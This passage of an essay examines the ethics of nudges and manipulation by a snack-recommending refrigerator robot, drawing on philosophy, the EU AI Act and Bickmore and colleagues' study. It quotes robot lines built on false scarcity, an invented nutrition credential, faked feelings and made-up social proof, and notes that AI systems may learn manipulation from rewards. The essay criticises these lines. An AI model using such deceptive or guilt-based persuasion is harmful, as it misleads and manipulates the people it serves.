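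They reject two simple ways of setting the standard. One would allow only nudges that ordinary people can already spot easily, which would rule out many useful ones. The other would train everybody to spot nearly everything. That would take a lot of work, and some effects of wording seem to persist even in people who think carefully. It would also defeat one purpose of nudges, which is to spare people from thinking hard about every small choice, and most people do not want to be on guard every time they open the refrigerator.

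A third approach relies on experts to act as whistleblowers. Ivanković and Engelen think this is useful but insufficient, because it leaves everyone else dependent on the experts and puts no limit on how many nudges pile up. In the version they defend, people can pay little attention most of the time and more when it matters to them. This requires basic education about mental shortcuts, public debate about what nudges are for, and enough experts to warn people. It also requires a public register where the government lists its nudges and their aims, so people can look up the ones they would want to avoid.

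Ivanković and Engelen designed all this for democracies, and a kitchen has no elections or parliamentary debates, but the register would transfer fairly well. A manufacturer could list each of the robot's lines with its technique and purpose, much as Bickmore and colleagues did for their prototype's recommendations. Ivanković and Engelen also require the entries to be precise and the nudges to be stable enough for people to recognise them in daily life. A robot that composes a new sentence every evening would fail the stability requirement. It would need something closer to a log, where the owner could look up yesterday's remark and its purpose.

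Experience can also make people watchful. Ivanković and Engelen distinguish nudges that people can see coming from those they recognise only afterwards, such as a fake pothole painted on a road to slow drivers down. A driver who brakes and then sees the trick may not brake there again. An owner who hears three evenings in a row that the yogurt is about to run out will probably learn in the same way. A robot that changes its technique each time gives the owner less chance to learn.

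### Hansen and Jespersen's four-way table

Hansen and Jespersen classify nudges by their visibility and by the kind of thinking through which they work. They hold that every nudge acts on automatic thinking, but that some then engage reflective thinking, so that the person makes a deliberate choice. They call a nudge transparent if it lets people work out both its aim and its method.

| | Transparent | Non-transparent |
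|---|---|---|
| Engages reflective thinking | Calorie counts on a menu | An ice-cream freezer with its lid off |
| Works through automatic thinking alone | A flashing light above the salad bar | A cafeteria laid out so that people head for the salad before the meat |

The flashing light is an added example. Hansen and Jespersen's main example for that cell is the relaxing music airlines play during boarding, which calms passengers before they think about it, although they can easily tell what it is for. Diners would look towards a flashing light just as automatically, and would know at once that somebody wanted them to see the salad. The freezer is in the reflective row because the customer decides to buy an ice cream, although that decision follows a craving that the open lid set off.

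Hansen and Jespersen assign different duties to each cell. They find the calorie counts generally acceptable. Whoever installs the light should be ready to explain it and give people an easy way to complain. The manager who rearranges the cafeteria has to tell the diners and should perhaps get their general consent.

Hansen and Jespersen are strictest about the freezer lid, and argue that policymakers should avoid nudges of that kind unless each person consents to the particular instance. Their reason is that people hold themselves and each other responsible for deliberate choices, so the customer takes responsibility for a decision that somebody else has secretly shaped. They call this manipulation of choice, although it is disputed whether being hidden is what makes an influence manipulative.

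Parts of the yogurt recommendation belong in different cells. "Have the yogurt" on its own belongs with the calorie counts, since it prompts a choice and its aim is obvious. The robot's glance at the pot steers the eater's attention, so it would belong with the light if the eater notices the glance and with the cafeteria layout if not. The warning that the yogurt is running out is nearer to the freezer, because its aim is obvious but most people would not recognise the technique. Hansen and Jespersen accept that some nudges fall between cells.

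Pelle Hansen (2017) later revised the definition in notes for a panel discussion, adding that people must also be able to infer who is behind a nudge for it to count as transparent. A recommendation with a hidden sponsor would therefore fail even if its aim and technique were plain. Hansen also treats transparency as an empirical matter that varies with people's competence, so a copywriter may recognize the technique in a line that works on a ten-year-old in the same home.

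### Resisting what one has not noticed

Many writers want nudges to be visible because they think that nobody can resist an influence without noticing it. De Marco and Douglas set out the argument in steps:

1. A nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist.
2. A nudge is easy to resist only if the person can easily become aware of it.
3. A person can easily become aware of a nudge only if it is transparent.
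4. Therefore a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent.

Most defenders hold a weaker form of the first step, that being hard to resist counts heavily against a nudge but isn't decisive. The third step is nearly true by definition if "transparent" means that the person could easily notice the relevant facts, but false if it means that somebody disclosed them, as the example of Sunstein in the cafeteria shows.

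The argument depends mostly on its second step, which has support in the literature. On Saghai's account, people can easily resist an influence only if they can, without much effort, become aware of the pressure on them and hold back the urge it triggers. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby wrote that it is hard to see how people could easily avoid something they are unaware of.

De Marco and Douglas reply with a story. Giovanni runs a company and wants the staff to buy the expensive, unhealthy snacks in its cafeteria, so he has the cafeteria workers put them at eye level and doesn't tell the office staff. Jacob has avoided unhealthy food for years because he wants an athletic body. He sees the snacks, looks for something healthier and takes that. He doesn't know that the position of food can affect anyone's choice, or that Giovanni arranged it. De Marco and Douglas conclude that Jacob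 easily resisted the nudge.

Liliana's case answers a possible objection that Jacob resisted nothing, because the snacks never tempted him and he made no effort. She is on a diet, and the snacks do tempt her, partly because of where they are. She reminds herself why she is dieting and that one exception makes the next one easier, and she leaves them on the shelf. She knows no more about Giovanni's plan than Jacob does. If Jacob did not resist because he made no effort, and resisting was not easy for Liliana because she made a small one, it is hard to imagine what would count as easy resistance.

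One could object that Liliana resisted only the craving the nudge caused, not the nudge itself. De Marco and Douglas find this implausible, but they change the story to answer it. In the new version, Liliana imagines that the chocolate pudding is mud, and her craving fades. She has now undone the nudge's effect on her desires as well as acting against it, and she still doesn't know about the nudge.

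A critic could still say that resisting a nudge means intending to go against it, which people can do only if they know it is there. De Marco and Douglas accept that this is one way to resist, but not that it is the only way. If it were, Giovanni's nudge would be hard for Jacob to resist, which is implausible because Jacob walks straight past the snacks. It would also be unclear why resistibility mattered morally. Suppose a cafeteria puts fruit at eye level, and a diner who feels only a faint pull towards it takes the cake she would have taken anyway. On the critic's definition, there would be a strong objection to the fruit display merely because she did not know its purpose.

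The stories refute the second step as a general rule, but they are less reassuring about the people nudges are most likely to affect. Jacob has a settled habit, and Liliana has a plan she can recall at the counter. A person with no view about snacks has less to resist a craving with, and noticing where the craving came from might be the only thing that makes them stop.

De Marco and Douglas doubt even the weaker claim that transparency tends to make a nudge easier to resist. An employer might enrol staff in a pension plan by default and explain that the aim is to raise their savings. Some employees would take the explanation as expert advice and find it harder to opt out. A robot that explained its choice of yogurt by citing a dietitian could have the same effect.

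They claim only that resistibility is a poor reason for demanding transparency, which leaves room for other reasons. One applies to spoken recommendations but not to shelves. Liliana could ignore Giovanni's display without understanding it because it gave her no information. "The yogurt is about to run out" gives her a reason to take the yogurt, and if she believes the warning, she may do so after thinking sensibly about it. Willpower would not help her there, because she would need to know whether the warning was true and why the robot gave it.

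There is little time to tell her at the refrigerator. Bickmore and colleagues cite research that found the door stays open for about seven seconds on average, so they kept explanations out of the recommendation. Their robot invited people to chat only after they had taken a snack. An owner could ask about the yogurt then and use the answer the next time she chose a snack, though it would come too late for that evening's choice.

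## What makes an influence manipulative

Suppose a robot's owner reaches for a bag of crisps and the robot says, "I will be sad if you take the crisps." Many people would call the remark manipulative even though the owner knows what it is for. Whether they are right depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers disagree about that.

Suppose the robot has no feelings and its makers know this. They wrote the line because guilt makes some people put snacks back. Suppose also that the owner once asked for help eating fewer crisps.

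Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) begins with ten tactics that people commonly call manipulation. They include charm, nagging, exaggeration, guilt trips and emotional blackmail, such as threatening to sulk if the other person doesn't give in. The robot's remark is close to a guilt trip and a little like the threat to sulk. Every well-known definition of manipulation fits some of these tactics well and others poorly.

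### Reflection and concealment

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) calls an attempt to influence people's choices manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" their ability to reflect and deliberate. The clearest case is subliminal advertising, which gives viewers nothing to reflect on. In a milder case, an official warns that skipping some precaution will triple people's risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk would rise only from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The warning is true, but the official chose the wording that frightens people most.

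Without the word "sufficiently", the definition would cover a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice. The word sets no fixed threshold, which Sunstein accepts because he thinks manipulation comes in degrees. He thinks friends who describe an option with a grave look and a frown are mildly manipulative at most, and a robot with an expressive face could easily use the same expressions.

Sunstein also admits that his definition may miss a type of case. Some judgments are properly automatic, and his examples include an immediate attraction to certain foods. If a friend uses vivid pictures to put someone off such a food, this may be manipulation even though nobody needed to deliberate about liking it. He sets the problem aside, but it matters for snacks because few people think they ought to reflect before wanting one.

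Sunstein later changed his wording slightly, defining manipulation in *Defining Manipulation* (2025) as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". The change from "engage" to "respect" could matter for guilt trips, because a guilty person may think hard about the choice. An owner could think carefully about whether to disappoint the robot, and the robot's remark might still be a disrespectful way to change their mind. In his book *Manipulation*, also from 2025, Sunstein offers two separate accounts and doubts that any single definition covers everything.

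Other writers think concealment is the essential feature. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition covers a surgeon who steers a patient towards an operation by saying that 90 percent of patients survive it rather than that 10 percent die. It also covers gaslighting, in which one person leads another to distrust their own judgment.

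But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are hard to miss. Radim Belohrad tried to save the idea by proposing that manipulators hide their intentions, even when the influence itself is obvious. That explains Iago, who poses as Othello's friend while plotting to destroy him, but not a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, since the parent knows exactly what the teenager wants.

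### Bad reasons and indifference to reasons

Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for such states. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if someone dwells on something that hardly matters to the choice. Iago is again the best example, because he gives Othello false beliefs and unjustified jealousy. The account also covers many guilt trips, in which the target feels guiltier than they have reason to.

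Its supporters disagree about whose standards count. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's own, so someone who sincerely believes that the guilt is deserved is not manipulating anyone. Others hold that the influence is manipulative only if the emotion is out of place, whatever the influencer thinks.

The counterexamples are tactics that work on people who see their situation accurately. The target of emotional blackmail may give in because they correctly believe that the blackmailer will otherwise sulk for a week, and none of their feelings need be obviously misplaced.

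Michael Klenk grants in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that Noggle's view, often called the trickery view, avoids counterexamples that undermined its rivals, but he argues that it still fails. On his own account, published in 2022, a manipulator uses some method of influence without caring whether it shows the other person a reason to do what the manipulator wants. This account fits a company that tests hundreds of sales pitches and keeps whichever sells most, even if nobody there intends to deceive or frighten anyone.

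Klenk's proposal seems to count too much as manipulation, including dressing up for a first date. People who dress up rarely ask whether their clothes give the other person a good reason to like them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses dressing up as a problem for theories that equate manipulation with non-rational influence.

### Pressure short of coercion

In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King discussed a case that closely resembles the robot's remark. A doctor makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it anyway, partly to stay on good terms with the doctor. The patient could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Faden, Beauchamp and King treated such cases as manipulation. They placed manipulation between rational persuasion, which puts no pressure on people,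 and coercion, which people can hardly resist.

Manipulation does not always involve pressure, since Iago manipulates Othello without putting any on him. Most writers who discuss pressure therefore claim only that it is one way to manipulate. Even this claim is doubtful without some restriction, because a small charge for a plastic bag puts pressure on shoppers and nobody calls it manipulation. Joel Rudinow suggested in 1978 that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer directs it at a supposed weakness in the other person.

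In 2025 Noggle tried to unify trickery and pressure by arguing that both work through mistakes. On this account, someone who gives in to pressure acts akratically, or against their better judgment. This may describe an owner who thinks the crisps are fine tonight but puts them back to stop feeling guilty. But an owner who decides that avoiding the guilt is worth giving up the crisps has chosen sensibly and made no mistake. The pressure was the same in both cases, so it is hard to see why only one should count as manipulation.

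### Where the accounts disagree about the crisps

| Account | Is "I will be sad if you take the crisps" manipulative? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Probably, to a mild degree. The owner learns nothing about the crisps. | The robot also reminds the owner of the goal they set. |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | No. The owner hears the remark and sees its purpose. | The makers secretly chose the line because this owner gives in to guilt. |
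| Faulty beliefs or emotions (Noggle in 1996) | Yes. Nobody will be sad, so the guilt is out of place. | The makers sincerely believe that the robot can be sad. |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Yes, if the makers cared only that the line works. | They keep only lines that show owners a reason. |
| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | Yes, if the remark makes taking the crisps awkward. | The owner finds a sad refrigerator funny. |

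Changing the speaker shows how Noggle's account and the pressure account differ. Suppose a man says the same sentence to his wife, whose doctor has warned her about salt. He really will be sad, and it is reasonable for her to care. On Noggle's account he is probably not manipulating her, but on the pressure account he may be, because his sadness makes the crisps just as awkward to take. The robot's version is worse in one respect, because its makers invented the sadness. An owner who knows this may still feel guilty without having any false beliefs.

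The hidden-influence account of manipulation is the least convincing, because guilt trips are a standard example of manipulation and people usually notice them. Concealment is better understood as a common tactic of manipulators than as what makes an influence manipulative.

Some philosophers have stopped looking for a single definition. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that cases of manipulation merely resemble one another, sharing features such as exploiting a psychological weakness, being hard to see through or having effects the person does not want. He also denied that manipulation is typically bad, since people often use a little of it to smooth over social awkwardness. Anne Barnhill has suggested that in applied ethics, identifying the feature people object to often matters more than agreeing on a definition. In the case of the crisps, that feature is that the makers invented a feeling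 so that the owner would feel guilty about hurting it.

### Do nudges manipulate?

The political theorist T. M. Wilkinson, as quoted by Sunstein, defines manipulation in *Nudging and Manipulation* (2013) as "intentionally and successfully influencing someone using methods that pervert choice", and says it treats people as "tools and fools". On this definition, changing what people do is not enough to make a nudge manipulative. If crisps end up at the back of a cupboard by accident, nobody has been manipulated, because nobody intended to influence anyone. If a robot tries to guilt its owner out of eating crisps and the owner eats them anyway, the robot has not manipulated the owner, because the attempt failed.

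Deciding which methods "pervert" choice is hard, and Sunstein observes that the word's meaning is not self-evident. He argues that nudges are generally not manipulative, because reminders, warnings and plain information engage people's judgment, and defaults are unavoidable and easy to reject, provided that nobody hides anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus about which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Even plain information can be suspect if someone has selected it carefully, as when a label lists a snack's calories but omits anything that might count in its favour.

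Some influence is inevitable, as defenders of nudges often point out, but that does not justify every influence. The encyclopedia gives the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a subway train so packed that passengers cannot help bumping into each other. Jones uses the crush to knock a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The inevitable bumping does not excuse the shove. Similarly, the fact that something has to sit at eye level in a refrigerator does not justify every choice of what to put there.

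Wilkinson also thought that manipulation does not always infringe autonomy, because people can consent to it. Sunstein imagines an alcoholic who asks his wife to help him quit by any technique she can think of, including manipulation. He thinks such explicit requests are unusual and warns against guessing that someone would consent when it is possible to ask them. By asking for help with crisps, the robot's owner agreed to the goal but not to guilt trips as a method.

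### Announced guilt and an unnoticed shelf

Suppose the makers have the robot explain during setup that it has no feelings, that it will still claim to be sad when the owner reaches for crisps, and that guilt makes some people put them back. The owner can turn this message off. The makers have stated their method and motive, and they have a reasonable defence, since the owner wanted to eat fewer crisps. They could well pass the publicity test.

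Three weeks later, the remark may still make the owner feel guilty about a machine that cannot be sad. The announcement has corrected any false belief, but it has not made the guilt more appropriate or the crisps less awkward to take. Sunstein gives human examples of open influence that may be manipulative, such as a father who urges his adult child to visit by mentioning the years he spent raising the child and that he may not live much longer. Sunstein concludes that manipulation, if used at all, should usually be transparent, but that consent, rather than transparency, justifies it.

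This difference matters in a shared home. If one owner hears the announcement and chooses to keep the line, but the owner's teenage son hears it and never agrees, the robot manipulates the owner with permission and the son without it, even though the makers have been equally open with both. The makers may struggle to defend the line to the son and so fail the publicity test, but they would fail because the line manipulates him, so the test can only catch manipulation that someone is already able to recognise.

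Sunstein accepts that someone who cares about a person's welfare might have to manipulate them when time is short. But choosing a snack is not urgent, and the robot could raise the subject at breakfast, so a company can't justify manipulation by saying that the refrigerator door is open too briefly for a proper argument.

An influence can also fail the publicity test without being clearly manipulative. Suppose a manufacturer puts a refrigerator's fruit tray at eye level to help owners who want to eat more fruit, and one such owner never notices the effect. If the manufacturer refuses to explain the layout because rivals might copy it, it fails the test's requirement that it be willing to defend its method.

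The tray's placement is manipulative on the hidden-influence account, but probably not on the others. It draws the owner's attention to fruit, which is relevant to what the owner wants, so it doesn't lead the owner into a faulty state of mind. It also puts no pressure on the owner, and the manufacturer did consider whether owners had a reason to eat fruit. If the tray is at eye level only because it fits nowhere else, the case for calling it manipulative is even weaker, since Sunstein holds that manipulation requires an intentional manipulator.

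### The European Union's prohibition

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, but the law already prohibits certain kinds of manipulation by AI systems. The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and took effect on 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator's page *Prohibited practices*. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

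The details come from the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which it published two days after the ban took effect. In its announcement, the Commission described them as non-binding and noted that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. Besides involving an AI system that somebody sells, supplies or uses, a prohibited practice must meet three conditions, all at once:

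1. **Technique:** the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. **Material distortion:** the technique aims to change people's behaviour, or does change it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
3. **Significant harm:** the resulting behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

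The EU AI Act's condition on technique is broader than some of the philosophical definitions. The European Commission includes techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist, so a guilt trip could qualify despite being obvious. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives a narrower description, in which the ban targets manipulation that people do not notice. The ban also doesn't require any person to intend the manipulation. An AI system might pick up manipulative behavior from its training data, or learn it because people rewarded the results. Sunstein and Wilkinson would call this manipulation only if someone intended to manipulate.

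Material distortion means a substantial effect on a person's ability to decide. The European Commission normally considers the effect on an average member of the affected group, but authorities may look at a particular individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. The Commission also says that people may need to understand how a system could affect their behaviour to make an informed decision. An owner who doesn't realise that the robot's sad remarks change what they eat might therefore lack relevant information. Even so, one sad remark would rarely impair an adult's judgment enough to meet the legal threshold.

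### Could a snack cause significant harm?

Most snack advice doesn't meet the harm condition. According to the European Commission, the harm may be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether it can be undone. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally aren't serious enough, and neither is a twinge of guilt or going without crisps for an evening. If a robot manipulates someone into eating an apple, the apple is unlikely to harm them, so the practice is probably lawful under this article, however manipulative it is.

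Advice about food and health can still become dangerous. In one of the European Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. The chatbot would fall under the ban if the company could reasonably expect some users to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack or similar harm, and took no suitable precautions, even if it meant no harm.

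The nearest equivalent for a snack robot may be a user with an eating disorder. Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026) note in *Reaching the last mile?* that general advice to exercise and eat healthily can be wrong for someone with anorexia. A robot that used guilt to discourage such a person from eating could plausibly cause serious harm. A robot that pressed sugary drinks on someone with diabetes every night might also cause serious harm. The Commission counts cumulative effects, so a company could not defend itself by arguing that each drink was small. Authorities would still have to show a plausible link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm, which would be difficult when someone has many other reasons to drink sugary drinks.

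Article 5(1)(b) gives some people extra protection by prohibiting AI systems from exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but it too applies only when the harm is significant. The European Commission's examples include a robot that forces an older person into activities against their will and seriously damages their mental health. Loneliness alone is not a qualifying vulnerability, though exploiting it could fall under Article 5(1)(a).

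Consumer law may cover more cases than the AI Act when the robot sells food. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which applies alongside the AI Act, covers misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy. A false claim that made someone order another case of juice might breach the directive even if it damaged no one's health.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July. It added two prohibitions to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). They concern AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The ban on harmful manipulation stayed in place. A separate duty to tell people that they are dealing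 with an AI system has applied since 2 August. The owner of a talking refrigerator generally knows this already, and the duty does not require an explanation of why the refrigerator claims to be sad.

### Acceptable and manipulative nudges for stroke patients

Designers need to know where the line falls before a regulator or court finds it for them. Marsfeldt and colleagues tried to draw it for a chatbot that supports people recovering from a stroke at home. Researchers in human–computer interaction worked through ten design questions, the last of which was when motivation becomes manipulation. Four legal scholars reviewed the analysis over three rounds, and a stroke clinician checked the results. The resulting paper pairs an acceptable nudge with a manipulative version under each of six principles:

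| Principle | Acceptable nudge | Manipulative version |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | Asks whether the patient wants to do their hand exercises now or later | Warns that recovery will fail unless they start now |
| Transparency | Explains that the exercises are part of the patient's rehabilitation plan | Tells the patient to exercise and gives no explanation |
| Truthfulness | Explains that today's questionnaire will help track recovery | Claims that 90 percent of similar patients never skip their exercises |
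| Proportionality | Says that medication supports recovery | Promises that medication will prevent another stroke |
| Care with vulnerabilities | Suggests a shorter session if the patient is tired | Says that skipping exercises means failing their family |
| The patient's own goals | Recalls the patient's goal of a daily walk and suggests going now | Says they should be walking 10,000 steps a day |

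The acceptable versions would be easy to adapt for a snack robot, which could remind the owner of their goal and ask whether they want fruit now or later. The line about failing the family is most like "I will be sad if you take the crisps", since both work by making people feel guilty towards someone else.

Some of the manipulative versions are less convincing as examples of manipulation. A chatbot that tells a patient to do their exercises without giving a reason is bossy, but it deceives nobody, and the patient can ask for a reason. On most of the philosophical accounts, such an order is manipulative only if it involves something more, such as pressure on a known weakness. The demand for 10,000 steps ignores the patient's goals, so it is more clearly bad advice than manipulation.

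The table's caption also overstates the law by presenting all six manipulative versions as grounds for exclusion under the AI Act. In the text, Marsfeldt and colleagues say that exclusion depends on the type of influence, the users' vulnerability and the likelihood of harm. A stroke survivor who exercises to exhaustion because a chatbot accused them of failing their family could suffer serious harm. A snack robot that made the same accusation to a healthy adult over a bag of crisps would be just as manipulative, but probably legal under Article 5. Marsfeldt and colleagues did not test the lines on patients, so the table is a guide to design, not evidence of how the lines affect people.

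## What snack robots have said and how people responded

Unlike Marsfeldt and colleagues, Bickmore and colleagues tested their robot's lines on people and recorded what those people took from the refrigerator. They also published its exact words, so readers can apply the publicity test to each line.

### Five trips to the refrigerator

The researchers used a furnished one-bedroom apartment at Northeastern University. Each participant sat in the living room and watched half an hour of comedy clips from YouTube. The clips stopped five times. Each time, the television showed the words "Get a snack!" and a two-minute countdown began. The participant then had to fetch exactly one snack but didn't have to eat it.

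The refrigerator held seven healthy snacks and seven unhealthy ones, which the researchers chose by Nutri-Score, a food label that grades nutritional quality from A (best) to E (worst). A human-sized robotic head with an animated face sat among the food at eye level. The researchers had asked 136 people online to rate 26 combinations of face and voice, and used the one rated most acceptable. Participants knew the refrigerator contained a robot, but learned about the hidden operator only afterwards.

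Of the 21 people who completed the study, 13 heard the robot recommend healthy snacks. The other eight, the control group, heard the same robot tell facts and stories about refrigerators without recommending anything.

People who heard recommendations took the recommended snack on 54.9 percent of trips. From the control group's choices, the researchers estimated that people would have taken the same snack anyway on 21.3 percent of trips. If the recommendations made no difference, a gap that large would turn up only about five times in a thousand (p = .005).

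The evidence that people chose more healthily is weaker. Those who heard recommendations took a healthy snack on 73.1 percent of trips, against 56.3 percent in the control group, and with so few people this gap could be due to chance (p = .117). The gap is about 17 percentage points, half the 34-point gap in compliance. Taken at face value, this means that half of the increase in compliance came from people switching from one healthy snack to another, say from water to yogurt. Such switches would do little for people's health, but they would benefit a company that sells yogurt.

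The recommendations may also have made choosing quicker. People took 14.3 seconds to pick a snack when the robot recommended one and 21.4 seconds when it didn't. Bickmore and colleagues conclude that the robot reduced deliberation, and one participant was glad not to have to think about what to eat. However, the control robot talked about refrigerators, which may have slowed people down. The statistical test also seems to treat every trip as a separate observation, although the same few people made all of them, so the result looks more certain than it is.

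Participants in both groups kept the refrigerator door open for about 45 seconds, far longer than the seven seconds typical at home. They accepted the robot's invitation to chat on 85 of 95 trips. They had two minutes to fill and had never used a talking refrigerator before, and both factors would matter less on an ordinary evening at home.

About nine in ten participants were college students, and their average age was 25. They rated the importance of a healthy diet at 8.4 out of 10, so most of them probably had little objection to the robot's aim. Each session lasted one afternoon or less, and the researchers wrote one line for each snack rather than tailoring lines to each person. The study is fairly good evidence that a short recommendation from an unfamiliar robot can change which snacks people pick up, but it cannot show what happens once the robot knows someone's habits or the person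 has heard the same recommendation many times.

### Five lines and the publicity test

The robot had five lines, two of them for fruit.

| Snack | Technique | What the robot said | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yogurt | Scarcity | "We're going to run out of yogurt soon!" | Few pots left |
| Overnight oats | Authority | "As your certified nutrition robot, you should take the MUSH overnight oats" | A certificate in nutrition |
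| Fruit | Liking | "I love how you take care of yourself" | A robot with feelings, and a person who eats well |
| Sparkling water | Reciprocity | "I pre-chilled it just for you" | A favour done for this person |
| Fruit | Social proof | "The other volunteers I've worked with all chose fruit" | A record of what the others took |

Some lines can be justified in an experiment but not in a product. The university's ethics board approved the study, and the researchers told participants about the hidden operator before they left. A company whose home robot used the same lines would have to defend them to the people who heard them, and none of the five lines would pass this publicity test as written.

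To defend the yogurt warning, the company would have to reveal how many pots were left and why it had mentioned them. Bickmore and colleagues say they stocked the refrigerator from a local market, but nothing in their account suggests that yogurt was scarcer than anything else. A false warning gives the eater a made-up reason to hurry, which nobody could defend to them. Even a true warning is an odd reason to eat yogurt, since someone who hears that one pot is left might take it or leave it for a flatmate. If the robot can count the pots, it could say "There's one yogurt left" and let the person decide. It would then have to say the same about the last bag of crisps, or admit that it only mentions shortages of the food it is promoting.

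In the line about oats, the robot also says that their protein "fits your needs right now". Nothing in the paper supports this or the certificate. The researchers asked participants about their diets, but they don't describe using the answers to choose what the robot said. The oats' good Nutri-Score does support a more modest claim. The line also names a brand, so a company that used it would have to reveal whether the brand had paid. Bickmore and colleagues mention no such payment.

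A false credential is a serious fault because people seem quick to credit robots with expertise, which makes them unlikely to check the claim. Participants rated this robot's knowledge at 5.95 out of 7 on average, even though more than a third of them had heard it talk only about refrigerators. Giorgi and colleagues (2025) found in *I am robot, your health adviser for older adults* that older people kept trusting a robot adviser whatever type of advice it gave, and that those who trusted it more followed its advice more.

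A robot's claim to authority can be true. In *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 39 studies and found six in which robots claimed some kind of authority. One robot told people that physiotherapists who specialise in exercise had programmed it. If that is true, the company can name the physiotherapists, and the claim passes the publicity test.

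The first line for fruit opens with a compliment. The robot cannot love anything, and nothing in the script connects the praise to what the person has done. Participants gave themselves an average of 6.5 out of 10 for healthy eating over the previous month, so the praise overstated how well some of them ate. The company would have to reveal that everyone hears the same compliment, and that it comes just before a request because people find it harder to refuse someone who likes them. In Monash Lens' *Diet and weight loss* (2020), a researcher who worked on diet robots said that a robot should be friendly enough to work with but should not misrepresent what it is. The researcher said "I understand how you feel" would not be convincing, because people know that robots can't. A robot could instead tell someone that they had taken fruit on their last two visits, if that were true.

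The line about sparkling water is harder to judge because it may be a joke. A refrigerator chills everything inside it, and the robot is a head with no arms. The designers wanted the line to be lightly humorous, and a company could happily explain a joke that everybody gets. But they also chose it to invoke reciprocity, the feeling that one ought to return a favour, and a person who gets the joke knows that the robot did no favour. If the company keeps the line because some owners feel they owe the robot something, the line fails the publicity test. However, a robot can take part in a real exchange. In a workplace study that Xu and colleagues describe, a robot asked people to do a small job, such as returning books, and then offered them exercise instructions in return.

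In its second line for fruit, the robot says that all the other volunteers chose fruit. The paper doesn't report how many did, but participants ignored the robot's recommendations on nearly half of their trips, so "all" seems unlikely. The designers had also fixed the wording in advance, so the robot would have said the same thing whatever earlier volunteers had taken. To defend such a line, a company would have to reveal whose choices it had counted and over what period. A robot that keeps records could provide that information. One workplace snack robot in Xu and colleagues' review told people that its recommendation reflected the preferences of everyone on their floor, which somebody could at least check.

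A vaguer appeal to popularity did not help the robot in *A Robotic Assistant for Personalised Diet Recommendation* (Raggioli, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2025). The robot showed 40 adults dishes on a screen that matched the tastes and dietary needs they had entered, and 80 percent accepted the first suggestion. For half of the participants, it responded to a refusal by arguing, with lines such as "everybody usually love it!" Four people in this half refused, and the robot persuaded none of them. They said they didn't like the dish or something in it. The robot had more success when it apologised and suggested something else, though four people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and nobody was going to eat the food.

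Bickmore and colleagues do not report compliance for each line separately, so their results can't show whether "Have the yogurt" would have worked as well as the doubtful claims.

### One line rewritten

The line about oats is the easiest to repair, because the researchers already had an honest reason to recommend them. For an owner who had asked for help with snacks, the robot could say:

> Try the oats. They have one of the two best Nutri-Score grades, and you asked for healthier snacks.

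The company can say that the robot names one snack and cites its grade to help with a goal the owner set. The eater can check the grade on the packet and the goal from memory. If the brand has paid nothing, the company has no reason to hide any of this. The robot would have to leave out the goal when speaking to a guest, who has asked for nothing.

The rewritten line still relies on authority, because most people can't work out a Nutri-Score, but that authority comes from a real grading system that anyone can look up. The grade also describes the food rather than the person, so the line no longer falsely suggests that the robot can tell what someone's body needs at nine in the evening.

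People stand at an open refrigerator only briefly, which is a good reason for the robot to leave out an explanation, but not to make a false claim. The rewritten line has 18 words, two fewer than the original.

Nobody has tested whether it would work, and an older experiment gives some reason to doubt that nutritional information makes people choose healthier snacks.

### Apples on the tray and cookies in the bag

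*Mining Behavioral Economics to Design Persuasive Technology for Healthy Choices* (Lee, Kiesler and Forlizzi, 2011) reported three experiments on snacks at work. The researchers wanted an alternative to giving people information, so they used three strategies from behavioural economics. The first makes the healthy snack the default or the more convenient choice. The second, planning, asks people to choose ahead of time, when they are less tempted. The third, asymmetric choice, places an option beside a clearly worse version to make it look better, such as a large apple next to a small one.

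A person delivered snacks to 61 university staff and graduate students on two afternoons. In the control group, 33 percent chose an apple over a cookie on the second day. Another group heard that the deliverer would bring only apples the next day unless they asked for a cookie, and 85 percent had an apple. A third group had to say in advance which snack they wanted, and 65 percent chose an apple.

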